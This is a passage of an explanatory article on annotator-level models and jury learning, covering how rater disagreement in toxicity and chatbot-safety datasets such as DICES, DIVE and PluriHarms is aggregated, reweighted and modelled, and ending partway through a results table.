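# Predicting individual raters and choosing the rating panel afterwards: annotator-level models and jury learning

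## How a rating dataset decides whose judgment a model learns

Annotator-level modelling uses machine learning to predict how particular people would judge a piece of content, such as a social media comment or a chatbot's reply. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) added a second step, in which someone chooses whose predicted judgments decide each case, and in what proportions. Both ideas respond to an old difficulty with training data. Software that filters abusive comments or steers a chatbot away from unsafe answers learns from examples that people have labelled, and people disagree a good deal about what counts as abusive or unsafe. In the toxicity dataset used in *Jury Learning*, raters scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the researchers reduced those scores to toxic (1 or higher) or not toxic (0), raters disagreed with each other 35.9%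 of the time.

A rater, called an "annotator" in much of the literature, is a person who labelled items in a dataset. A panel, or jury, is the set of raters whose actual or predicted judgments decide a case. Its composition is the rule for allotting its seats, and the verdict is its single decision.

### From many ratings to one label

A developer usually pays several people, often three to five, to label each item, because any one of them may make a mistake, and then merges their answers. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) lists the common methods as majority vote, averaging, and adjudication, in which an expert, often one of the researchers, resolves disagreements. The classifier is trained only on the merged label, also called the aggregated label, and not on the separate ratings.

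Much the same happens when developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two candidate replies to a prompt, a reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as standard practice in RLHF too.

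Merging raters' labels is sensible for many tasks. If a photo either contains a dog or does not, and raters make mistakes independently, the majority of five people will be right more often than one person. Merging becomes a problem when the minority had reasons for disagreeing. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each rater's labels with the majority label on the same items, across eight tasks, using a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For spotting disgust in a text, 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3. For sentiment, over 450 of 1,481 raters scored similarly low. If anything, these scores overstate agreement, since each rater's own vote helped determine the majority label.

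Race made some difference in the sentiment data, where White raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37. But the spread within each group was about five times that gap, and the researchers found no significant difference by gender or politics. Most of the people whom the vote overrides in that dataset do not form a clear demographic group.

Majority labels can also contradict each other. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) give the example of two sentences that contain the same phrase but are rated by different sets of people. Most raters of the first sentence find the phrase offensive, while most raters of the second do not. The merged data then contain two sentences with much the same content, one labeled hateful and the other harmless, although every rater may have been consistent.

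Training on every separate rating instead of the result of a vote still merges the raters' judgments if the model gives only one answer per text. Under the usual squared-error training, the model's best answer is the average of the ratings, so a group that supplied more of them has more influence on the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a related result for reward models, which receive the prompt and the replies but not the rater's identity. When such information, which they call "hidden context", is missing, standard training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability, across all the alternatives, that a rater drawn from the pool prefers it.

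One example is an admissions chatbot that learns from customer feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The feedback is counted by which option each person prefers, regardless of how much it matters to them, so a mild preference among many wealthy users outweighs a pressing need among a few poor ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

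### The implicit jury

Gordon and colleagues call the mix of people who decide in this way the "implicit jury". They measured it by calculating each demographic group's share of the raters for each comment, then averaging those shares over the dataset. In their toxicity data, the implicit jury was 74% White. That figure reflects who signed up for the labelling work, and a developer who trains a classifier on the dataset adopts this jury without making a decision about race.

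In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test how much the mix of raters affects the finished model. They began with 3,000 tweets that many people had rated for offensive language, and imagined a population split equally between type A people, who see offence less readily, and type B people, who see it more readily. A representative dataset had six ratings of each type per tweet. The researchers then deleted three of the six type B ratings for each tweet and trained a new model on what was left.

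The new model's probabilities diverged from the true share of raters who saw offence, and the gap grew as the two types became more different. Its F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, hardly changed, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem. Copying the three remaining type B ratings, so that each type again supplied six, brought the probabilities back in line with the true share. The benefit was less clear for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. The researchers invented the two types, and real groups overlap much more.

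### Ten raters and one reply

For example, ten people rate a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, and the developer blocks any reply that more than half the panel calls unsafe. Eight raters belong to group A, and two of them call the reply unsafe. The other two raters belong to group B, and both call it unsafe.

| | Raters | Call it unsafe | Weight per rater, pooled | Weight per rater, equal seats |
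|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | 10% | 6.25% |
| Group B | 2 | 2 | 10% | 25% |
| Panel's share for "unsafe" | | | 40%: passes | 62.5%: fails |

When the ratings are pooled, four of ten people object and the reply passes. If each group instead holds half the seats, the same ratings give an objection rate of 62.5%, the average of group A's 25% and group B's 100%, and the reply fails. The verdict flips whenever group B holds more than a third of the seats.

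The 40% and the 62.5% are both weighted figures. Pooling gives group A 80% of the weight only because recruitment happened to produce that share of raters. A majority vote also removes the disagreement, because it records the reply only as "safe", and a classifier trained on that label learns nothing about the four people who objected.

The equal-seats figure is also weak because group B's half of the panel consists of two people, each of whom counts four times as much as anyone in group A. By Leslie Kish's formula from survey sampling, ten raters weighted like this carry about as much information as 6.4 raters weighted equally. Another twenty people from group B might also have called the reply unsafe, but two ratings are very weak evidence of that.

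### Three responses to disagreement

Researchers have dealt with split ratings in three main ways, which Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace through more than 110 works.

**One approach treats disagreement as error.** It assumes that each item has one unknown true label and that each rater reports it with a personal error rate. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the labels and the error rates together. It starts with estimated labels, calculates how often each rater departs from them, uses those error rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. This works well for catching careless raters, but it handles dissent poorly. A rater from group B who regularly sees harm where group A sees none will look unreliable, and the method will discount that rater's objections.

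A model can **predict the distribution** of raters' judgments of a new reply, such as "40% of raters would call this unsafe". This represents their views more accurately than the single label "safe" and flags contested cases. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply, and these models distinguished cases where raters disagreed from cases where they agreed markedly better than standard reward models did.

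An annotator-level model estimates how a particular rater would rate a given text. Gordon and colleagues built their juries on a model of this kind.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with separate tasks for predicting the distribution of ratings and each rater's score. In one item, a character named Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Four raters scored the response's sarcasm from 1 to 6 and gave 1, 3, 1 and 2. In the distribution task, systems had to predict that half the raters chose 1, a quarter chose 2 and a quarter chose 3. In the individual task, they had to predict which rater gave which score. The three best systems in the distribution task all predicted individual scores first and then combined them into a distribution.

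Individual judgments can't be recovered from a pooled distribution, so the choice of method matters to anyone who wants to change the panel later. If, in the ten-rater example, four of the eight people in group A had objected and neither person in group B had, the pooled distribution would still be 40% unsafe, but giving the groups equal seats would produce a figure of 25% instead of 62.5%. A model that predicts only the pooled figure outputs 40% in both cases, so later reweighting can't recover the difference. A model that predicts each rater's judgment can estimate the result for any panel drawn from the ten, even on a reply none of them has seen.

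There are intermediate options. A developer who has the separate ratings can reweight them before training, as Eckman and colleagues did, but must then train a new model for each panel composition. A model could also predict one score per group, which would let someone shift panel seats between groups A and B, but not later choose the panel by age if the groups were defined by something else.

These methods work only if the individual ratings still exist. Prabhakaran and colleagues sort published datasets by how much they include: only the merged label, the distribution of labels, each anonymous rater's labels, or those labels along with facts about the rater. A later user can reserve seats for a demographic group only if the dataset includes facts about the raters. Datasets with only the merged label were the most common when the paper was written. The two preference datasets that Zhang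 and colleagues studied were public only in merged form until the team released the individual ratings. One of them, HelpSteer2, had also left out the samples on which raters disagreed most.

### Juries of language models

The phrase "LLM jury" usually refers to a panel of several large language models that judge another model's output, as in *Who can we trust?* (2026). A developer combines their scores, hoping that a mixed panel will cancel out the quirks of any single model. Unlike in jury learning, no member of the panel represents a particular person, so there is no individual's rating record to check it against.

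A larger panel of models does not approximate a crowd either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models answer three sets of language questions for which many human answers already existed. Depending on the set, the panel matched the full human distribution as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per question would. Because the models' errors overlap heavily, the researchers extrapolate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise this number above about four.

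### Where the disagreement comes from

Predicting individual raters' labels is worthwhile only if the differences between raters are meaningful. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" for plausible variation, where people do their best and still differ. Some of the disagreement in a dataset is of this kind, but some comes from tired raters or badly worded items.

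*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses two imagined raters, who judge the same remarks twice, to separate the sources of variation in ratings. On "You're being ridiculous", one says offensive both times and the other says inoffensive both times, because they hold different standards. On "Oh, that's just perfect", both change their answers between sessions, because the remark is unclear without context. On a third remark, one rater makes a mistake the first time and corrects it the second. A harder case is a rater who thinks sarcasm is offensive but keeps failing to notice it. Because that rater's answers are consistent, a model would treat them as reflecting a distinct point of view.

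A single round of ratings is not enough to distinguish errors from legitimate differences in judgment. A second round helps, and so does asking raters to review their own answers. The *VariErr NLI* dataset (2024), by Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues, used this kind of review. Four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, they assessed all the answers, including their own, without knowing who had given them. The review revealed errors among the differing answers, but legitimate differences remained.

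Chew and colleagues analysed these data under two definitions of a mistake. Under the first, a departure from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a mistake, though that figure is probably too high because the measure of ambiguity came partly from the ratings themselves. Under the second, an answer the rater later rejected, mistakes depended heavily on the rater and hardly at all on the item. With only four raters, this is suggestive at best.

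Evidence from tasks closer to toxicity and chatbot safety suggests that disagreement has mixed causes. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of one dataset's comparisons and 24% of another's. In the samples they examined by hand, over 75% of the disagreements involved length, complexity, a vague prompt or similar issues. Most of these disagreements reflect real differences in taste, but not a clash of moral outlooks between social groups.

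In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three raters review their disagreements on 47 English comments. Many came from errors or from answers that the other raters accepted as equally correct, and most of the rest were differences of interpretation. The raters had already agreed on whether each comment was toxic, so the exercise concerns why a comment is toxic and provides little evidence about disagreements over whether it is. Raters also contradict themselves, about a quarter of the time in one study that Xu and Jurgens cite.

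Reweighting magnifies all of these sources alike. Suppose one of the two group B raters in the earlier example misread the reply and would have called it safe on a second look. Correcting that vote lowers the equal-seats figure from 62.5% to 37.5%, and the reply passes. Correcting the same mistake by one of the objectors in group A lowers the figure by about six points, and the reply still fails.

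## Datasets that show how a real panel would have voted

In the ten-rater example, two people held half the weight, and a single misreading by either of them changed the verdict. With more raters, one person's mistake is less likely to change the verdict. A few research groups have collected dense ratings, in which dozens of raters or more judge each item. With dense ratings, someone who wants to know how six Black and six White raters would have judged a conversation can pick twelve such people from the dataset and count their votes. When ratings are sparse, most of those twelve never saw the conversation, so a model has to predict their votes.

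### Five raters per comment

The toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used for their juries is sparse, with only five of its 17,280 raters scoring each comment. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) gathered 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and paid US residents to rate them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They first scored candidate comments with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and favoured the score ranges where people in a pilot had disagreed most. All five raters gave the same score on only 15% of the comments in the dataset.

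Each participant received a set of 20 comments, and the same five people rated every comment in a set. That makes about 538,000 ratings, an average of 31 per person, so some people must have rated more than one set. A grid with a row for each rater and a column for each comment would be 99.97% empty. Two raters picked at random have at best about a 1 in 2,800 chance of having rated any of the same comments, so for nearly all pairs nobody can check directly whether they agree.

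Kumar and colleagues chose five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They counted how many ratings it took for the share calling a comment at least moderately toxic to come within 10% of the ten-person figure. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five for 78%, and each further rater added little. The test is generous because the first five raters are half of the ten they are compared with. It also measures only the pooled share, not how well five raters represent the views of any group within the pool.

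The ratings capture LGBTQ+ participants' views badly. About 16% of the participants identified as LGBTQ+. If the sets of comments were assigned at random, around 42% of the comments had no LGBTQ+ rater, and only 3% had three or more. Yet with other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ participants' odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants. A developer who wanted to give LGBTQ+ people half the seats on a panel could look up a verdict for some comments, but the LGBTQ+ half of that verdict would usually rest on one person's opinion.

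The main argument for the sparse design is cost. Participants received $1 for every 20 comments, so five raters per comment cost roughly $27,000 before fees, and a hundred would have cost about $540,000. On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per text means covering fewer texts, and a classifier that will process new comments every day needs training on many texts.

### Every rater judges every conversation

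In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent their budget on collecting raters' opinions. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. The researchers started with about 8,000 conversations from the development of LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. In these conversations, which had at most five turns, people were told to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. The researchers drew two samples from them.

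For DICES-350, the researchers chose 350 conversations, trying to split them evenly between ones that earlier raters or experts had labelled safe and ones they had labelled unsafe. They then recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Every rater judged every conversation, which gave 43,050 judgments, or 36,400 after the researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work.

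DICES-990 has 990 conversations and a separate pool of 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each person rated only part of the sample, and each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. There were about 72,000 judgments before filtering. The paper also gives much larger totals, over 2.5 million for the two sets together, which count the answer to every sub-question separately.

In DICES-350, each rater's overall safety rating was based on their answers to 16 questions. These followed a question about whether the conversation made sense, and covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A single "yes" made the rating unsafe. If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the rating was unsure, and it was safe only if every answer was "no". Just over 60% of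 the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The one-"yes" rule is strict, and sometimes odd, since a reply that promotes a celebrity counts as much as one that helps somebody commit violence. It also gives each rater 16 chances to make a careless mistake. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time on each question, and the slips are independent, that rater will call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Real slips probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but they would still affect any panel that votes with the overall rating. The dataset includes the answer to each question, so a user can recompute every vote under another rule, such as counting only harmful content.

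When every rater has voted on every conversation, a user can find a panel's verdict by choosing its members, looking up their votes on the conversation and applying a threshold. The user can also draw thousands of different panels with the same composition and see how often they disagree with one another, which no sparse dataset allows. A researcher can test an annotator-level model by hiding some of the votes, having the model predict them and comparing its predictions with the actual votes.

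### The crowd and the expert

A trust and safety expert at Google also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked each label. Aroyo and colleagues compared these labels with the raters' majority vote and found that the two differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%.

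Ordinary people may be more relaxed about chatbot safety than professionals, but part of the gap could also come from the majority rule, under which the crowd's label is "safe" even when 45 of the 104 raters object. If objections from a third of raters were enough for a flag, the crowd's label would match the expert's in many of these cases. The lower threshold would presumably also add to the 4% of cases where only the crowd objects. Anyone with the data can count how the labels change under different thresholds.

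The expert's label isn't correct by default either. These experts write the guidelines that Google's raters follow, so their labels mostly reflect how company policy applies to a conversation. They may well notice dangers that a layperson would miss, but a developer who uses the expert label wherever it conflicts with the crowd has also chosen a panel, in which a few experts provide the only label that counts.

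### Nineteen people who lost their seats

Before this analysis, the researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast compared with the others or giving every conversation the same label. The paper gives the make-up of the pool before and after the removals, and subtracting one from the other gives the make-up of the removed group.

| | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
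|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latino | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The filter removed nineteen raters, too few to support a theory about why it removed men more often than women and removed no Latino raters. The pool was evenly split by gender before the filter and 55% female after it.

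More worryingly, a filter of this kind can remove one end of the range of opinion along with the careless raters, so those people will not be among the candidates when someone later composes a panel. Somebody who marks all 350 conversations "safe" may be clicking through for the money, or may sincerely believe that a chatbot's words hardly ever harm anyone. Views of this kind are not rare. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 30% of the participants would never remove a comment from an online platform. Speed is also ambiguous, since a person with a very permissive standard has less to think about.

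Removing raters can change verdicts. Suppose 53 of the 104 remaining raters call a conversation unsafe. If the 19 removed raters had all called it safe, the full pool would have voted 70 to 53 that it was safe, and the conversation would have passed. The same would happen with any number of unsafe votes from 53 to 61. This is the extreme case, and most of the 19 probably did poor work. Still, it is sensible to compute important verdicts both with and without the excluded raters.

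### How many raters a group's share needs

Whether 104 people are enough depends on whom they represent. If a developer wants only the opinions of those 104 people, their votes provide them without any estimation. Usually, though, the 23 Black raters who remain in DICES-350 represent a much larger group, and another 23 would have voted somewhat differently.

Basic statistics give a rough idea of how far a sample's vote can differ from the whole group's. Suppose 40% of the raters sampled from a group call a conversation unsafe. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group that would call it unsafe, calculated with Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook one in small samples. If exactly 40% of the whole group would call it unsafe, a majority of the sample could still do so by chance, reversing the group's verdict. The last column shows how often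 that would happen.

| Raters from the group | Call it unsafe | Plausible share in the whole group | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12% to 77% | 32% |
| 25 | 10 | 23% to 59% | 15% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | 2% |

A 40% result from five raters establishes very little about the whole group. With 25 raters, the group's true share could still be above or below 50%. It takes around 100 raters for a 40% result to more or less rule out a majority. Precision grows with the square root of the number of raters, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

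After filtering, the racial and ethnic groups in DICES-350 have between 13 and 25 members each, so they all fall in the middle row or worse. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. On a single conversation, two groups of 25 need to differ by roughly 27 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Crossing race with age, as the recruitment plan did, leaves fewer than eight people on average for each combination.

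Averaging over all 350 conversations helps answer some questions, such as whether these 23 Black raters object more often than these 25 White raters. It doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few raters, because if several of them happen to be unusually strict, they will be strict on every conversation. The calculation also assumes that each group is a random sample, but these raters volunteered for paid labelling work, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

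### Thirty small groups and a thousand images

*DIVE* (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) extends the approach from chatbots to image generators. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 pairs of a prompt and its resulting image from an earlier public challenge to get harmful pictures out of such systems. Five raters trained in safety policy had already labelled each pair, and the researchers prioritised the pairs on which opinions had split most evenly. The set has 450 pairs involving bias, 300 that are sexually explicit and 250 that are violent.

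The team recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, formed by crossing two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The 637 raters who remained after quality checks used two five-point scales to score how harmful each image seemed to them and how harmful they thought others would find it. Unlike the DICES-350 raters, each saw only about 50 of the 1,000 pairs.

That yields 32 ratings per pair, spread almost evenly over the 30 groups, so an image has about 16 ratings from women and about six from Black raters. *DIVE* therefore has many ratings per image for each gender and few for each ethnicity, but for each of the 30 groups it is no better than a sparse dataset. Someone who wants a panel of Black Gen Z women will find 20-odd of them in the dataset, but usually only one and sometimes two have rated any given image.

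The ratings can still be used to test whether members of such groups agree with each other. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between its members and everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.30 for Black Millennials and 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters. Only these three results remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups tested. The ratio was 0.98 for all men, 1.04 for all women, and 0.83 for Latino and East Asian raters of Generation X, who were less cohesive than a random mix of raters.

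Agreement across the whole dataset was low, at 0.24 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). If Black Gen Z raters agree with raters outside the group at about that level, a ratio of 1.39 puts agreement within the group at roughly 0.33. That is noticeably higher, but members of the group still disagree with each other much of the time, so one rater picked to fill a seat for the group could easily vote differently from many of the others.

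The researchers also simulated something close to a panel vote. They drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everybody else, averaged each set and checked whether each average crossed the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that the remaining raters would have passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450. White raters instead passed 17 bias images that the others flagged. In each of the three categories of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

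These counts show how a difference in averages affects decisions. In the bias category, choosing a Black panel instead of a panel of everyone else changes the outcome for about one image in eighteen. This figure is rough. The researchers picked images that had already divided people, so the share would be lower in ordinary use. Also, only about six Black raters scored each image, so all 100 repetitions drew on the same few people. Repeating the draw shows how the result varies among those six, but a different six might flag different images.

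In DICES, the expert was much stricter than the crowd. In *DIVE*, however, the policy-trained raters passed many images that the diverse pool found harmful, especially in the bias category, and so did two automatic safety classifiers. This comparison depends on the threshold, and the diverse raters look stricter partly because their score was the higher of their two harm ratings. Still, professional raters do not always object to more.

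### Newer datasets

Dense safety data remain scarce, although 2026 has added some. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 US raters scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. A language model wrote versions of each request that ranged from innocent to plainly dangerous, and the team favoured the middle of that range when selecting prompts. One prompt that divided raters was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

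Besides demographics, *PluriHarms* includes each rater's experience of online toxicity and answers to questionnaires on moral values and empathy. A user could reserve seats for people who rank high on respect for authority, as well as for people of a certain age. The researchers excluded eight other participants who failed attention checks, which told them to give a rating within a stated range. This is a better test than the DICES criterion of identical labels, because a person can pass it whatever their views on harm. However, the raters judged requests, assuming that the AI would answer them helpfully, so their votes can't be used to judge whether a particular reply was acceptable.

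Other new datasets are designed to cover more places. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI risk across languages and cultures, three bilingual raters with experience of the relevant country judge each response. For India, it used twelve raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. The ratings reflect local knowledge that a US crowd doesn't have, but three raters drawn from a pool of four are too few to compose different panels.

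| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Share of the grid filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 | 0.03% |
| DIVE | 1,000 | 637 | 32 | 5% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 173 | 60–70 | 35–40% |
| DICES-350 (before filtering) | 350 | 123 | 123 | 100% |
| PluriHarms | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Data on raters' geography is especially scarce. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) went through 1,062 candidate records for *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* and found only eight safety datasets that included both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They then sorted countries into four groups by how residents answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably call unsafe.

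In DICES-990, 130 conversations, 13% of the total, drew objections from only one of the two groups of raters. The group with more traditional values, in effect the Indian raters, objected to 107 of them, and the other group, in effect the Americans, objected to 23. A company that tested its chatbot only with American raters would have passed those 107 conversations. In most of the other datasets, the equivalent share was between 10% and 14%.

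These percentages depend heavily on the probability threshold. Saakyan and colleagues counted an item if they estimated a more than 50% chance that one group would object and the others would not. When they raised the threshold to 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%. Their formula can also give a high probability from very little data. They included groups with as few as three raters on an item, and if two of the three objected, the formula gives a 69% chance that most of the group would object.

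### What the dense datasets leave out

The two DICES sets together contain 1,340 conversations, and *PluriHarms* has 150 prompts. That is enough to study how panels differ, but it covers few of the subjects people disagree about. In DICES-350, about 77 conversations (22%) concern race and about 25 concern medical topics, which is very little data for estimating how a panel of older women would judge a chatbot's medical advice. The DICES conversations also come from people who were trying to provoke bad responses, so the share a panel rejects doesn't show how much it would reject in everyday use.

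DICES-350 also offers few categories for choosing panel members, mainly gender, race or ethnicity, and age band. In the toxicity data, Kumar and colleagues found that race made only a small difference, with an odds ratio of 1.13 for minority participants relative to others. Two traits missing from the main DICES-350 categories were associated with much larger differences. The odds ratio was 1.84 for people to whom religion is very important, compared with those to whom it is not important, and 1.48 for people who had been targets of online abuse, compared with those who had not. These figures concern social media comments and may not apply to chatbots, but the densest data quite possibly let users choose panels by traits that matter less than the missing ones. Later statistical analyses of the DICES raters examined how much even the recorded traits explain.

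Finally, the chatbot in DICES, LaMDA, predates ChatGPT, and its replies were short and often clumsy. More than 40% of the DICES-350 conversations were benign, mostly banter. Current models write long answers and carry out tasks over many steps, and their failures can be much harder for a layperson to spot. The votes in DICES still accurately record what those raters thought of those replies, but however dense they are, they don't cover other replies. To learn how the panel would vote on a current chatbot's reply, a developer has to recruit the panel again or predict its members' votes.

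## Models that predict each rater's judgment

Researchers have built several kinds of model to predict votes that raters never cast. The models differ mainly in how they represent the rater.

### The task and the loss

A dataset with separate ratings is a long list of triples, each consisting of a text, a rater and the label that the rater gave the text. An annotator-level model takes the text and the rater as input and outputs a predicted label. Training adjusts the model to make a total error, called the loss, as small as possible. In the notation of Xu and Jurgens, slightly simplified, the goal is:

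$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\ f_\theta(x_i, a_j)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $a_j$ is a rater, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave text $i$. $A_i$ is the set of raters who labelled text $i$. The function $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers in it that training can change. The penalty $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label the rater gave. It is usually the squared difference for ratings on a scale and cross-entropy for categories. Cross-entropy is large when the model gives a low probability to the label the rater chose.

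The inner sum covers only the people who labelled the text, so the empty cells of the grid don't count as errors. Each rating adds one term to the loss, so a rater with 100 ratings contributes five times as many terms as a rater with 20, and fitting the busiest raters reduces the loss most.

Squared error can also lead a model to predict a rating that the person would never give. If someone would rate a comment 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the best prediction is 1. In the toxicity data, 1 is the lowest rating that counts as toxic.

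If the model ignored $a_j$, it would give everybody the same answer, and the result would be the pooled model described earlier.

### One output head per rater

The most direct design gives every rater a separate output. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, as an encoder shared by all raters. Each rater also has a "head", a small output layer that converts the 768 numbers into a prediction of that rater's answer. When three people have labelled a post, training on it adjusts their three heads and the shared encoder based on those heads' errors, and leaves the other heads unchanged.

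The researchers first tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. They compared the shared model with 18 separate models, one per rater. The shared model predicted individual labels better, with an F1 score of 63.2 against 60.9, and took 22 minutes to train instead of 158. Its encoder learns from all the posts, whereas each separate model learns only from the posts its own rater labelled.

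The other six tasks were to detect different emotions in Reddit comments, with 82 raters. The researchers reported how well the majority vote of the predicted labels matched the majority vote of the real ones, so these results don't measure how well the model predicted individual raters. On hate speech, the heads scored 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. On the emotions, the heads scored higher than that model for joy and sadness and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

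Some raters had supplied too few labels. Of the 82 raters, 29 had fewer than 1,000 in the training data and six had fewer than 100. Only 1.6% of the labels for fear were positive, and some heads had no positive examples to learn from. With only the 53 raters who had more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better than the majority model on four of the six emotions, again by small margins. The spread of the heads' predictions, which the majority model can't provide, also generally tracked actual disagreement among raters better than standard measures of a model's confidence did.

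Most crowdsourced datasets contain far fewer than a thousand labels per rater. The toxicity data would need 17,280 heads, and each would have to learn 769 values (one weight for each of the 768 numbers, plus a constant) from an average of 31 ratings. This shortage of ratings looks like a bigger problem than the computation, since all the heads together have about 13 million values, a fraction of the size of BERT. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues worried mainly about the computation that thousands of heads would require, and suggested one head per cluster of similar raters instead.

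### Rater embeddings

A rater embedding is a much more economical way to represent a person. Every rater gets a list of numbers, and everyone shares the same output layer. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, built a simple version called AART (Annotator Aware Representations for Texts). It adds the rater's numbers to the text's numbers, position by position:

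$$g(x_i, a_j) = e(x_i) + f(a_j)$$

The text embedding $e(x_i)$ comes from a BERT-type encoder. The rater embedding $f(a_j)$ starts out random and is learned during training. The shared output layer turns the sum of the two embeddings into a label.

Adding the two parts has a drawback if the output layer is a single linear one, as the paper's description suggests. The layer then processes the parts separately and adds the results, so the rater's part has the same effect on the output for every text. Such a model can learn that a rater is stricter than average, but not that the rater is strict about insults to religion and relaxed about swearing. This may also be why the method works well with few ratings, since overall strictness is easy to estimate from 20 or 30 labels.

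AART's loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \sum_j \lVert f(a_j) \rVert_2 + \alpha \sum_{j,j'} \mathcal{L}_C(j,j')$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on individual labels. The second penalises large rater embeddings, so a rater's embedding stays close to zero unless moving it clearly improves the fit to the ratings. The third compares pairs of raters who labelled the same text, pulling their embeddings together if they gave the same label and pushing them apart if they didn't. The settings $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ control the weights of the last two terms.

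The third term requires raters who judged some of the same items. In the toxicity data, almost all the usable pairs would come from within the groups of five people who rated the same set of comments.

Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART to a model with one head per rater and to a model that learned only the majority label. They calculated an F1 score for each rater and averaged the scores, so a rater with ten labels counts as much as one with a thousand.

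| Dataset | Raters | Average labels per rater | Majority-label model | One head per rater | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |

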